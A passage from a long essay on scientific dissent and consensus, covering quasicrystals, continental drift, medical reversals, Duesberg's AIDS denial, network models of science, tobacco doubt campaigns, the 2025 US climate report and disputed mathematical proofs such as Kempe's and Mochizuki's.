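The most famous opponent was Linus Pauling, who had won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on chemical bonds. In 1985 he argued in *Nature* that Shechtman's alloy consisted of twinned cubic crystals. To match the data, he proposed a repeating block of more than a thousand atoms, far more than in most metals.

Pauling's idea was harder to refute than it sounds. In an ordinary crystal, the spots along a line are evenly spaced. In Shechtman's pattern, their distances from the centre grew by a factor of about 1.618, the golden ratio, which is not a ratio of whole numbers. But ratios of whole numbers can come arbitrarily close to it, as 13/8 (1.625) and 34/21 (1.619) show. A large enough repeating block will therefore fit any measured positions to within the error of measurement. More precise measurements may then require a new block, and in 1987 Pauling changed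 his, proposing one of 820 atoms.

By then other laboratories had obtained fivefold patterns from areas so small that twins should have shown up separately. Many crystallographers still wanted evidence from X-rays, which they trusted more than electrons, but the early grains were too small for X-ray work on a single piece. In 1987 An-Pang Tsai and colleagues in Japan made a stable quasicrystal from aluminium, copper and iron, which could grow slowly into larger pieces. X-rays gave sharp spots with the same forbidden symmetry. Most of the remaining sceptics accepted quasicrystals over the next few years, though Pauling maintained his twinning explanation until he died in 1994.

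In 1992 the International Union of Crystallography published a new definition of a crystal as any solid with "an essentially discrete diffraction diagram", meaning a pattern of sharp spots. The definition no longer mentions repetition. Like the vote on Pluto, this changed only the meaning of a word. "No crystal has fivefold symmetry" is true under the old definition and false under the new one. But Shechtman's critics had also claimed that his alloy was made of repeating patterns, which was false under either definition.

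Shechtman received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2011. According to the Nobel committee's popular account, when his paper appeared, other crystallographers recognised patterns they had seen themselves and explained away as twinned crystals. Some went back to their old notes and found eightfold and twelvefold symmetries. The biologists who counted 46 chromosomes before Tjio and Levan did had likewise disbelieved their own evidence.

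### Wegener's torn newspaper

In 1912 Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since drifted apart. Most geologists thought continents stayed in place, although they had trouble explaining some fossils. Fossils of *Mesosaurus*, a small aquatic reptile, are found only in southern Africa and South America. *Glossopteris*, an extinct plant, grew on all the southern continents and in India. The standard explanation was that land bridges had once crossed the oceans and later sunk.

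Wegener thought the land bridges were physically impossible. Gravity measurements indicated that continents are made of lighter rock than the ocean floor and float on denser material below, so a bridge the size of a continent could not have sunk. He also had evidence that the continents had moved. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and a belt of folded mountains that ends at the Cape seems to continue in Argentina. Ancient glaciers had left debris in India and southern Africa at a time when forests grew in places that are now much colder. He compared the continents to pieces of a torn newspaper. If the edges match and the lines of print run across the tear, the pieces were surely once joined.

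But some of Wegener's evidence was bad. He concluded from old measurements of longitude that Greenland was moving away from Europe by metres or even tens of metres a year, hundreds of times faster than the true rate. He also suggested that the Earth's rotation and the pull of the Sun and Moon moved the continents. The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys correctly calculated that these forces were far too weak to push continents through the ocean floor.

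In *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999), Naomi Oreskes argues that the lack of a mechanism, the reason textbooks often give, can't fully explain why geologists rejected drift. Geologists had accepted the ice ages without agreeing on what caused them, and the sunken land bridges had no convincing mechanism either. Drift also had a candidate mechanism by the late 1920s, when the British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed that heat from radioactive elements keeps the rock beneath the continents slowly circulating and that this carries the continents along. His proposal is much closer to the modern view than anything Wegener suggested. When geologists did accept moving continents in the 1960s, they still disagreed about what drives them.

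Oreskes looks for the reasons mainly in the United States, where opposition was strongest. American geologists had learned to consider several hypotheses at once and to build theories from fieldwork. Wegener's book struck many of them as advocacy by someone who had settled on his conclusion and then looked for support. They also had a working theory of how the crust floats, which assumed that the crust reaches the same depth everywhere. Surveyors had used it with great success, but it fitted badly with drift, because colliding continents should crumple and thicken. At a symposium in New York in 1926, Rollin Chamberlin repeated a colleague's remark that to believe Wegener, geologists would have to forget everything they had learned in 70 years and start again.

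Some critics objected to the evidence itself. They said Wegener had to bend the coastlines to make them fit, and asked why a single continent should have held together for most of the Earth's history and then broken up. These were fair objections, and Wegener, who died on an expedition to Greenland in 1930, could not answer all of them.

### What the rocks remembered

The evidence that changed most minds came from magnetism. When lava cools, grains of iron minerals in it line up with the Earth's magnetic field and stay that way. The field is level at the equator and points straight down at the north magnetic pole. In between, if the field averages out to that of a bar magnet along the Earth's axis, its dip I at latitude λ follows the rule

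tan I = 2 tan λ.

Suppose a geologist in southern England, at latitude 52°, finds an old lava whose magnetism dips at 30°. The magnetism of lava that cooled there today should dip at about 69°. A dip of 30° corresponds to a latitude of only 16°, so the rock seems to have formed much nearer the equator.

In the 1950s, British groups around Patrick Blackett and Keith Runcorn found many results of this kind. Runcorn at first preferred to think that the poles had moved, not the continents. He could test this by comparing continents, because the Earth has only one north magnetic pole at a time. Rocks in Europe traced one path for the pole over hundreds of millions of years, while rocks in North America traced a path of similar shape farther to the west. The two paths roughly coincided if one closed the Atlantic. By 1956 Runcorn had accepted that the continents had moved.

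Many other geologists were unconvinced. They thought rocks might have been magnetised again long after they formed, and in 1960 Allan Cox and Richard Doell, two leading American specialists, judged the evidence for drift inconclusive. Their caution was defensible, since one unnoticed problem could have affected many of the measurements.

Magnetic surveys from ships then provided a test of continental drift with different weaknesses from the earlier evidence. In the early 1960s Harry Hess of Princeton suggested that new ocean floor forms along mid-ocean ridges and spreads out on both sides. Geologists already knew that the Earth's magnetic field sometimes reverses, so that a compass needle would point south. In 1963 Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews at Cambridge combined the two ideas. If both were right, the sea floor should have stripes of normal and reversed magnetism parallel to the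 ridge, and the stripes on one side should mirror those on the other.

Geologists could also predict the widths of the stripes. Cox, Doell and others had dated the reversals from lavas on land and put the latest one at about 700,000 years ago. If the sea floor moves away from a ridge at 4.5 centimetres a year, that reversal should appear 31.5 kilometres from the ridge on each side, and earlier ones at distances proportional to their ages. In 1966 Walter Pitman and James Heirtzler published a magnetic profile recorded by the research ship *Eltanin* as it crossed a ridge in the South Pacific. The two halves of the profile mirrored each other almost perfectly, and the spacing of the reversals matched the dates from land.

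This agreement would have been an extraordinary coincidence under any theory in which the ocean floor stayed still. Cores of mud from the sea bed soon showed the same sequence of magnetic reversals, and in 1967 researchers found that earthquakes along the ridges moved rock in the direction that seafloor spreading required. Most earth scientists accepted within about two years that continents move. Vine and Matthews had needed only a ship's magnetometer and some dated lavas, but nobody had either in Wegener's lifetime.

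### Whether the delays were reasonable

| | Claim made public | Most of the field persuaded | What arrived in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulcers | 1983 | About 1994 | Trials of antibiotics |
| Quasicrystals | 1984 | About 1987 | Pieces large enough for X-rays |
| Continental drift | 1912 | About 1967 | Magnetic records on land and at sea |

Quasicrystals gained acceptance quickly because other laboratories could make the alloy and check its diffraction pattern within weeks. Ulcers take months to recur, so a fair trial takes more than a year even when everyone is eager to run one. Testing continental drift required instruments and ocean-floor surveys that hardly existed before the Second World War. Much of each delay was therefore time spent getting better evidence, and a community that had accepted these claims immediately would also have accepted many false ones.

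That excuses the experts for withholding acceptance, but it doesn't excuse those who treated the claims as not worth testing. Šešelja and Straßer think the bacterial hypothesis was worth pursuing even in the 1950s, because Freedberg and Barron had already shown how to answer Palmer. Šešelja and Erik Weber argued in 2012 that drift was also worth pursuing in the 1920s. A hypothesis can deserve a test at odds of one to twenty if the test takes few resources and the answer matters. The Greek ministry that turned down Lykoudis's trial didn't see this, but Skirrow did when he repeated Marshall and Warren's work. So did the Carnegie Institution of Washington, which in 1923 paid the South African geologist Alexander du Toit to compare the rocks of South America with those of South Africa.

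The critics who succeeded were also less alone than people tend to remember. Warren worked by himself for two years, but the 1988 trial had nine authors. Shechtman had three co-authors when he published in *Physical Review Letters*, and two theorists he hadn't worked with were about to predict his result. Du Toit, Holmes and several Swiss and Dutch geologists supported Wegener, and an American, Frank Taylor, had proposed moving continents before him. These allies made the claims more credible mostly by adding evidence. Skirrow had his own samples, and du Toit had seen the rocks on both sides of the Atlantic.

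Lykoudis came closest to being a lone critic. His thousands of supporters were his own patients, and none of them could check his claim in a way that others would have accepted as evidence.

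## How often dissenters are right, and whether dissent helps science

John Lykoudis was probably right about ulcers, but a stranger who read about his pill in 1966 had little reason to believe him. How much an outsider should trust a critic like him is a separate question from whether such critics help a scientific community. The community could gain from its dissenters even if most of them were wrong, just as an oil company can make money when most of its wells are dry.

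### Lists of vindicated mavericks

People defending a lone critic often produce a list of scientists whose colleagues first ridiculed and later honoured them. In *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander checks the first ten entries on one popular list and concludes that only about a third fit this pattern. One who does is the geologist J Harlen Bretz, who endured decades of scorn for saying that an enormous flood had carved the landscape of eastern Washington state. The chemist Svante Arrhenius doesn't fit because, although his examiners doubted his thesis, one of Europe's leading chemists travelled to Uppsala to try to recruit him. The list also includes Francis Crick and James Watson, although its compiler admitted that nobody had ridiculed them.

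Alexander relied partly on short online biographies, so he may have misjudged some entries. Even an accurate list would mislead an outsider, who needs to know what fraction of dissenters turn out to be right. The list can show only that some successful scientists were once dissenters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 scientists reject consensus claims and 20 of them are right. If textbooks later mention 15 of those 20 and 5 of the 980 who were wrong, then 75% of the dissenters in the textbooks were right, compared with 2% of all the dissenters.

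Failed dissent also goes mostly unrecorded. According to an essay in The New Atlantis, mainstream scientists almost never refute fringe papers in their journals, because they would get nothing else done if they answered every objection. Few readers could name even one of the 121 opponents of Einstein in the 1931 pamphlet.

Alexander also found that he had been less of a dissenter than he thought. He had believed he was defying the consensus by worrying that many published results wouldn't replicate, but a poll in *Nature* then found that 90% of scientists thought there was a reproducibility crisis and only 3% thought there wasn't. It therefore helps to check whether experts actually disagree with a critic before deciding whom to trust.

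### How often accepted claims fall

A critic can be right to reject a claim only if the claim is false, so it would help to know how often accepted claims turn out to be false. Nobody knows this for science as a whole. The best numbers come from medicine, where researchers have counted "reversals", or established practices that a trial found no better than an older or lesser treatment.

Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013), in *A decade of reversal*, searched ten years of one leading journal for medical reversals. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) extended the search in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, and *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* covered cancer journals.

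| Journals searched | Studies of established practices | Reversals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general journal, 2001–2010 | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Three general journals, 2003–2017 | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| Leading cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 495 | 64 | 13% |

One reversal concerned the long compression stockings that national guidelines recommended to prevent blood clots after a stroke. In a trial with about 2,500 patients, 10% of those who wore the stockings developed clots in the deep veins, compared with 10.5% of those who didn't. The stockings also harmed a small minority of the patients who wore them.

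These percentages probably overstate how often medical consensus fails, because researchers are more likely to run trials of practices they already doubt. Herrera-Perez and colleagues also counted a practice as established if doctors used it regularly outside research, which is a much weaker standard than acceptance by nearly all experts. They found systematic reviews confirming only 53% of their reversals, while the rest had an inconclusive review or none. The reversals are also weak evidence that lone critics tend to be right, since organised trials brought them about.

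In *Hirsch Index and Truth Survival in Clinical Research*, Poynard, Thabut and colleagues (2010) followed 474 conclusions about liver disease published in journals between 1945 and 1999. Six liver specialists judged each conclusion without knowing who had written it or when. They considered 60% still true, 19% obsolete and 21% false, and the researchers estimated that half of such conclusions last 45 years. Their measure of "truth survival" tracks acceptance rather than truth, because the specialists were giving their opinions and three votes out of six could settle a verdict. The conclusions also came from individual papers, and many never represented a consensus.

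The same study tested whether conclusions by prominent authors last longer. Scientists whose conclusions survived scored higher on a common measure of how often others cite their work, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for other factors, such as the type of study. An author's prominence is therefore weak evidence that a particular claim will last.

### Laudan's pessimistic induction

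Larry Laudan drew a much gloomier conclusion from the history of physics and chemistry. In 1981 he listed about a dozen once-successful theories that scientists now reject. They included the theories of phlogiston (a substance that burning objects were supposed to release), caloric (a fluid that was supposed to be heat) and the ether. He guessed that for every successful past theory whose basic entities we still believe in, there were six whose entities we don't. He was arguing against the claim that a theory's success shows it to be at least roughly true. Philosophers use the name "pessimistic induction" for the more general inference that today's successful theories will probably be rejected too.

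Stathis Psillos replied in 1999 that scientists often kept the parts of these theories that had produced the successes. Physicists no longer believe in caloric, for example, but they kept many of the laws of heat that its supporters had found. This is a good reply where historians can identify the productive parts without hindsight, but they cannot always do so.

Another reply, from Peter Lewis in 2001, is that Laudan's ratio could reflect how few early theories were true, rather than success being a poor sign of truth. Suppose that only 10 of 1,000 early theories were true, that all 10 were successful, and that 5% of the false ones were successful by luck. There would then be about 50 successful false theories and 10 successful true ones. Success would still be a good sign of truth, since it would be 20 times as common among true theories as among false ones.

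Ludwig Fahrbach argued that Laudan's examples are too old. If the amount of research doubles every 20 years, only an eighth of the research done by 2010 was done before 1950, and scientists had rejected most of Laudan's examples by then. Brad Wray answered that research had been growing for centuries, so a scientist in 1890 could have offered the same reassurance about the ether. Wray seems right, which leaves the size of the risk uncertain. The risk is surely smaller for a modest claim that scientists can check in several ways, such as the number of human chromosomes, than for a theory about a substance that nobody can detect.

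Even a high failure rate among accepted claims would do little to show that any particular critic is right. Suppose that 20 out of 100 accepted claims are false, and that each of the 100 has ten critics, who all propose different alternatives. If critics choose their targets no better than chance, 200 of the 1,000 critics are right to reject the accepted claim, but at most 20 have the right replacement. Real critics may choose better than chance, but an outsider would need evidence of that in the particular case.

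### Peter Duesberg and the cause of AIDS

Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a member of the US National Academy of Sciences, had better credentials than most critics. Smith (2024), in *HIV Denial in the COVID Era*, traces the movement denying that HIV causes AIDS largely to his 1987 paper. In it he argued that the virus was not sufficient to cause AIDS and that there was no good evidence that it was necessary. Gulf Today's *Farewell to Duesberg a godfather of scientific disinformation* (2026) quotes him as calling the virus "a pussycat". He blamed AIDS on recreational drugs and, later, on AZT, the first drug doctors used against HIV. He died on 13 January 2026, aged 89.

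His objection was not absurd in 1987, when researchers knew little about how the virus destroys the immune system. But his theory could be tested against the HIV theory in people with haemophilia, who injected clotting factors made from donated blood, because some batches carried HIV. If drug use caused AIDS, infected and uninfected patients should have died at similar rates. In 1995 Sarah Darby and colleagues reported on British men with severe haemophilia. Those without HIV died at about 8 per 1,000 a year, the same rate as before the epidemic. Among those with HIV, the rate reached 81 per 1,000 in the early 1990s. Duesberg blamed the clotting factor itself, but the uninfected men had been injecting it too.

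Duesberg's supporters didn't agree on an alternative. According to Smith, the Perth Group in Australia denied that HIV exists and dissociated itself from the organisation Duesberg belonged to.

Most researchers ignored Duesberg, but Thabo Mbeki, the president of South Africa, took him seriously. In 1999 Mbeki called AZT toxic and said the government would not provide it. The next year he invited Duesberg and other deniers to debate HIV researchers. More than 5,000 scientists and physicians signed a declaration that HIV causes AIDS, but Mbeki's government kept restricting nevirapine, a donated drug that prevents mothers from passing the virus to their babies.

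In *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008) estimated how many deaths and infant HIV infections the country could have prevented from 2000 to 2005. For each year, they compared the share of patients who got treatment with the share the country could feasibly have treated. In 2005, for example, about 320,000 people died of AIDS. The government was treating 23% of those in need, and the researchers thought it could have reached 50%. Applying that 27-point gap to the 320,000 deaths gives 86,400 preventable deaths. Over the six years, they estimated that about 334,000 deaths were preventable and that about 35,000 babies were born with infections that nevirapine could have prevented.

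The estimate depends on how much coverage the country could have reached by 2005. It falls to about 227,000 deaths if only 40% was feasible, and rises to about 503,000 if the country could have matched Namibia at about 70%. AIDSTruth's *New study confirms that AIDS denialism caused more than 330 000 deaths* cites a separate estimate by Nicoli Nattrass of 343,000 preventable deaths between 1999 and 2007, based on a South African province that defied the national policy. Both estimates measure the effect of the government's decisions, for which Duesberg was only partly responsible.

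Mbeki could have made a better decision without settling the scientific question. The manufacturer had offered nevirapine free for five years, and in a trial, a single dose each for mother and baby had cut transmission by 47% compared with a short course of AZT. Even someone who gave Duesberg a fair chance of being right should have accepted the drug, because wrongly refusing it would do so much harm.

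### Mill and Kitcher on the value of being contradicted

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill made the classic case for tolerating people like Duesberg in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that a rejected opinion may be true or partly true. Even if it is wholly false, he thought, people who never have to defend their own view forget the reasons for it and hold it as "dead dogma". He said that the beliefs we have most reason to hold rest on "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded". His example was Newton's physics, which Einstein later challenged. Mill said people could not be so sure of it if nobody were allowed to question it.

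Duesberg's dissent probably did some good of this kind at first. He objected that HIV didn't satisfy Koch's postulates, and researchers eventually answered him by pointing to laboratory workers who had developed AIDS after accidental infections. But he kept making much the same case for decades afterward. Mill gives a strong reason not to silence such a critic, but hearing an objection surely does less good once it has been answered well.

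The philosopher Philip Kitcher found a different benefit in 1990, which doesn't require anyone to hold an unpopular belief. He asked how a community should divide its effort between rival approaches. Suppose ten chemists want to solve a problem and exactly one of two approaches can work. Approach A has a 70% chance of being right and approach B has a 30% chance. Each chemist working on the right approach has a 30% chance of solving the problem, independently of the others.

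| Chemists on A | Chemists on B | Chance that somebody solves it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 68% |
| 8 | 2 | 81% |
| 6 | 4 | 85% |
| 5 | 5 | 83% |

If all ten chemists choose approach A because they think it's likelier to work, they do worse than if four of them work on the other approach. The tenth chemist on A adds almost nothing, because the other nine would probably find the answer anyway.

More surprisingly, Kitcher argued that ambition can produce this division. If all ten chemists work on A, each has about a 6.8% chance of getting the credit. One who switches to B has a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3), even though B is probably wrong. If each chemist chooses the approach that offers the better chance of credit, eight end up on A and two on B, which is close to the best arrangement. Real scientists don't know these probabilities, and a funding agency that pays only for approach A would remove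 the incentive. But the example shows that a community can explore an idea that everyone in it considers unlikely, so scientists can get much of the benefit of dissent by testing unpopular claims without believing them.

### When less communication helps

Kitcher's chemists know the odds from the start. In 2007 the philosopher Kevin Zollman studied what happens when scientists have to learn them from each other, using a model that the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal had developed. In the version that Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) use in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, with numbers filled in, it works like this:

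1. Doctors can choose between two treatments. Treatment A cures 50% of patients, and everyone knows this. Treatment B cures 55%, but the doctors know only that its rate is either 55% or 45%.
2. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence that B is the better treatment.
3. In each round, every doctor treats ten patients with whichever treatment seems better. Those who choose A learn nothing new about B.
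4. The doctors see their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to, and update their confidence by Bayes's rule.
5. The rounds continue until everyone has given up on B or everyone is more than 99% confident in it.

Each cure multiplies the odds in favour of B by 55/45, and each failure multiplies them by 45/55. Suppose a doctor who is 58% confident in B tries it on ten patients and cures only four. Her confidence falls to 48%, so she goes back to A. She has been only slightly unlucky, because B will cure four or fewer patients out of ten about 26% of the time.

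If every doctor sees every result, a run of bad luck can turn them all against treatment B. Nobody then tries it again, so nobody discovers the mistake. If the doctors are arranged in a ring and each sees only two colleagues' results, fewer of them see the misleading results. The others keep using B, and their results can eventually persuade everyone. Zollman found that poorly connected communities took longer to agree but were more often right.

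In 2010 he showed that stubbornness can have the same effect. Doctors who start with very firm opinions keep testing B despite a run of bad results, even if every doctor sees all the results. But when he combined stubborn doctors with poor communication, they disagreed for so long that the community did worse. His work supports dissent that lasts long enough to produce evidence and then ends. He illustrated it with Palmer's 1954 study of stomach bacteria, an awkward example because most doctors had already lost interest in the bacterial theory.

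Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that poor communication between scientists is beneficial only when the problem is hard, because there are few scientists, the treatments are nearly equal or the studies are small. If each doctor gave B to 1,000 patients instead of ten, it would cure fewer than half of them in less than one trial in a thousand, so there would be few misleading results to keep from spreading. Larger studies are usually a better remedy than keeping scientists from talking to each other.

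### Doctors who want to fit in

The doctors in Zollman's model always use the treatment they believe in. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) adds a desire to fit in. Each connected colleague who uses a treatment raises its appeal to a doctor by an amount *k*, and each who doesn't lowers it by *k*.

They simulated randomly connected groups of ten, with B again five percentage points better than A. With no pressure to conform, 96% of the groups settled on B. With *k* at 0.1, so that each colleague's choice counted for as much as ten percentage points of success, everyone used B in only 55% of the groups and everyone used A in 44%. With more options and *k* at 0.5, the groups did about as well as chance, finding the best of five treatments 19% of the time.

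In some groups, everyone used the worse treatment although some members privately knew the other was better. Weatherall and O'Connor compare these doctors to Charles Maitland, who had supervised a successful smallpox inoculation in Turkey in the early eighteenth century but hesitated to perform one in front of his colleagues in England. In the model, a doctor's belief in the better treatment has no effect if kept private, because nobody tests that treatment. The model leaves out cases where conforming is sensible because colleagues know something they can't easily share. Zollman had found in other work that following the majority can help when people can exchange only opinions.

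Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) modelled what people share in more detail than earlier models did. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, they simulated chemists choosing between phlogiston and oxygen. The "pluralist" chemists have a set of expectations under each theory and a degree of support for each. The "monists" have a single set of expectations, which they adjust as evidence comes in.

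In one simulated experiment, the evidence at first suggested that burning makes things lighter, as the phlogiston theory predicts, but later showed that it makes them heavier. Four of the 24 pluralists saw the new evidence clearly, while the other 20 saw only faint signs of it. When the chemists told each other which theory they favoured, the 20 switched to the oxygen theory. When they shared only what they expected under each theory, the 20 had not fully switched by the time the simulation ended.

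This gives some support to the counting model, since the opinions of better-informed colleagues helped people with little evidence of their own. But sharing opinions would presumably spread a mistake in the same way if the four had been misled. Hallgren and colleagues say their results don't establish that pluralism improves discovery, because their chemists can't invent theories or choose experiments. Both theories are also available throughout, so the model can't show what a community loses when it forgets one.

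### Doubt as a product

All these models assume that critics want to find the truth. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Naomi Oreskes and the historian Erik Conway describe critics who instead wanted to delay a conclusion. In December 1953, after a study found that cigarette tar caused cancer in mice, the heads of the major American tobacco companies met and agreed to counter such findings with research of their own. They set up a research committee under a well-known geneticist, and in 1954 it sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet emphasising research that favoured the industry. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo, "Doubt is our product." The industry's own researchers also found links between smoking and disease.

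Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner tested whether this could work without fraud. To Zollman's model they added policymakers who start out sceptical of treatment B and update on the results of the scientists they listen to. They also added a propagandist, who passes on every genuine result that favours A. With ten patients per study, about a quarter of the studies of B make it look worse than A, and the propagandist can pass all of these on. In many of their simulations, the scientists became more than 99% confident that B was better, while the policymakers became nearly certain that A was.

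The propagandist had less success when studies were large or when policymakers listened to more of the scientists. In another version, the propagandist paid for research and published only the favourable results. The propagandist did best by splitting the research into the smallest possible studies. With 1,000 patients, a propagandist could run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish the roughly 450 failures. A single study of all 1,000 would almost certainly favour B and leave nothing to publish.

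Weatherall and colleagues describe the result as a tug of war. On average, a policymaker's confidence in B changes each round according to

new confidence = *P* × *S* × old confidence,

where *P* is the propagandist's effect, which is always below 1, and *S* is the scientists' effect, which is always above 1. If *P* × *S* is below 1, every extra round of scientific debate moves the policymakers further from the truth. The slow disagreement that helps Zollman's scientists can therefore harm the people who depend on them.

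### Can anyone identify harmful dissent?

In 2015 the philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner proposed a way to identify dissent that holds back knowledge. Such dissent can take up scientists' time with objections they have already answered, or intimidate them into avoiding a subject. They argued that dissent from a claim is harmful in this way if it meets four conditions together:

- Wrongly rejecting the claim is likely to have severe consequences.
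- The dissenting research violates established standards.
- It accepts more risk to the public in order to spare producers, such as tobacco companies, from risk.
- The two kinds of risk fall mostly on different people.

The tobacco campaign meets all four conditions. Duesberg's dissent doesn't, because he was attacking a drug company's product, though it may have done more damage than most industry campaigns. His case isn't a counterexample, since Biddle and Leuschner offered their conditions as sufficient, not necessary. But anyone who relied on the conditions to identify harmful dissent would have missed his.

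Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann object that the conditions are hard to apply without taking sides. What counts as a severe consequence depends on people's values, and established standards may themselves be in dispute, as they were when toxicologists and epidemiologists disagreed about Bendectin. De Melo-Martín and Intemann also worry that scientists with sound objections would keep quiet for fear of the label. These are strong objections to using the conditions to exclude people, but they are weaker against using the second condition to examine a particular piece of work, because a critic can say which standard the work violates and where, and the dissenter can answer.

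### The 2025 climate report

The US Department of Energy provided a test in July 2025, when it published *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, had chosen John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer to write it. All five were established researchers known for disagreeing with mainstream climate science, and they wrote about 150 pages in roughly two months. On the day the report appeared, the Environmental Protection Agency cited it in a proposal to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, the legal basis for much American climate regulation.

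The five did not deny that carbon dioxide warms the planet. They argued that climate models tend to exaggerate the warming, that most kinds of extreme weather in the United States show no long-term trend, and that warming will probably do less economic damage than people think. The surveys that found 97% agreement don't refute these claims, because they measured agreement on whether humans are causing the warming, not on how much harm it will do.

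More than 85 scientists, organised by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, published a reply of over 400 pages in September. They went through the report's claims and concluded that it relied on errors and selective evidence and was unfit to guide policy. One complaint came from Zeke Hausfather, whose paper had found that most old climate models predicted later warming well. The report used a figure from the paper's supplement to cast doubt on models, but left out that main result. This is the kind of selective sharing that Weatherall and colleagues modelled, and any reader can check it against Hausfather's paper. The same month, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine called the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases "beyond scientific dispute".

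The report did make some fair points. For example, it criticised researchers for relying on a scenario with implausibly high emissions. But Hausfather and other mainstream scientists had already published that criticism, so policymakers could have learned of it without the dissenters.

The department had invited public comments and received tens of thousands. Environmental groups sued over how Wright had assembled the five authors, and he dissolved their group in September, before it had issued a revised report. The 85 scientists had spent several weeks answering the objections in detail, as Mill would have wanted, but the government body that raised them no longer existed to reply.

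## Mathematical proof when experts disagree

The 85 scientists who answered the Department of Energy's report had to judge how strong its evidence was, which is a matter of degree. Mathematicians have misjudged proofs and argued over them, even though a proof seems to leave less room for argument because each step either follows from what came before or doesn't. They accepted one invalid proof for eleven years, ignored an essentially correct one for about fifteen, and have argued about another since 2012.

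### Kempe's proof and Heawood's map

The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough for any flat map on which regions sharing a border must differ in colour. The London barrister Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879. He knew that every map has a region with five neighbours or fewer. He took such a region out, assumed that the rest of the map already had a four-colouring, and tried to put the region back. With three neighbours there is always a spare colour. Suppose instead that it has four, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in that order around it:

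1. Start at the red neighbour and mark every region you can reach by crossing only red and green regions.
2. If you never reach the green neighbour, exchange red and green in all the marked regions. No neighbour is red any more, so the missing region can be.
3. If you do reach it, the marked regions and the missing one contain a closed ring, with the blue neighbour on one side and the yellow on the other. Start at the blue neighbour and exchange blue and yellow instead. The exchange can't cross the ring to the yellow neighbour, so blue becomes free.

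Kempe's argument is correct for a region with four neighbours. For five neighbours, he sometimes needed two colour exchanges. In 1890 Percy Heawood, a lecturer at Durham, showed that the first exchange can break the ring of regions that keeps the second from spreading. He drew a map of 25 regions where following Kempe's instructions gives two neighbouring regions the same colour.

Heawood's map can be coloured with four colours by other means, so it refuted Kempe's proof but not the theorem. Kempe admitted that he couldn't repair the argument. Heawood could only adapt it to prove that five colours are always enough. Nobody had a valid proof for four until 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to work through nearly 2,000 cases.

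In 1885, mathematicians correctly believed the four-color theorem but mistakenly accepted Kempe's proof of it. They also had a second proof, by the Scottish physicist Peter Guthrie Tait, which was later found to have a gap too. Heawood could overturn this agreement without allies because anyone with four colored pencils could follow Kempe's instructions on Heawood's map and see them fail.

Experts can also fail to recognize a proof that is essentially correct. In 1952 Kurt Heegner, a German schoolteacher, published a solution to Gauss's problem of finding which number systems of a certain kind allow only one way of factoring a number into primes. He died in 1965. According to a reader's comment on the physicist and mathematician Peter Woit's blog post *ABC is Still a Conjecture* (Woit, 2021), number theorists acknowledged the proof as essentially correct only in the late 1960s, after Bryan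 Birch and Harold Stark had taken it up.

### What the abc conjecture says

The abc conjecture, proposed in 1985, is about whole numbers with a + b = c and no common factor. In 1 + 8 = 9, the only primes that divide any of the numbers are 2 and 3, and their product, 6, is less than 9. The product is usually larger than c. In 5 + 16 = 21, for example, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, and their product is 210. Of the 3,044 such sums with a and b no larger than 100, fewer than ten have a product smaller than c.

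Under the conjecture, for any fixed power greater than 1, only finitely many sums have a c larger than the product raised to that power. The sum 1 + 8 = 9 is one of the exceptions for the power 1.2, because 6 to the power 1.2 is about 8.6, but not for 1.25, which gives about 9.4.

The power has to be greater than 1, because there are infinitely many sums a + b = c in which c is larger than the product of the distinct primes dividing a, b and c. Any power of 9 gives such a sum, as in 1 + 80 = 81 or 1 + 728 = 729. The middle number is divisible by 8, so its distinct primes multiply to at most a quarter of it. Multiplying by 3, the only prime that divides the power of 9, gives at most three quarters of the middle number, which is less than c.

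Number theorists care about the abc conjecture because it would imply many other results. In one stronger version, c is always less than the square of the product of the distinct primes dividing a, b and c. If xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ, where x, y and z have no common factor, that product is at most xyz, which is less than z³. The stronger version would then make zⁿ less than z⁶, so n would have to be below 6. Mathematicians had proved the cases n = 3, 4 and 5 by the 1820s, so this would prove Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

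### A theorem in Kyoto

In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a very highly regarded number theorist at Kyoto University, posted four papers of more than 500 pages that ended in a proof of abc. Quanta Magazine's *Titans of Mathematics Clash Over Epic Proof of ABC Conjecture* reports that people who tried to read them found pages of new definitions, followed by long theorems whose proofs consisted of little more than a statement that the result followed from the definitions. The exception was Corollary 3.12 in the third paper, which has a nine-page proof. Everything else depends on this corollary.

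After a disappointing workshop at Oxford in 2015, Brian Conrad of Stanford received unsolicited emails from three mathematicians who had each followed the papers as far as Corollary 3.12 and got stuck there. They seem to have reached that point separately, so their agreement was stronger evidence than a joint letter would have been. It was evidence that the step needed a better explanation, but not yet that it was wrong.

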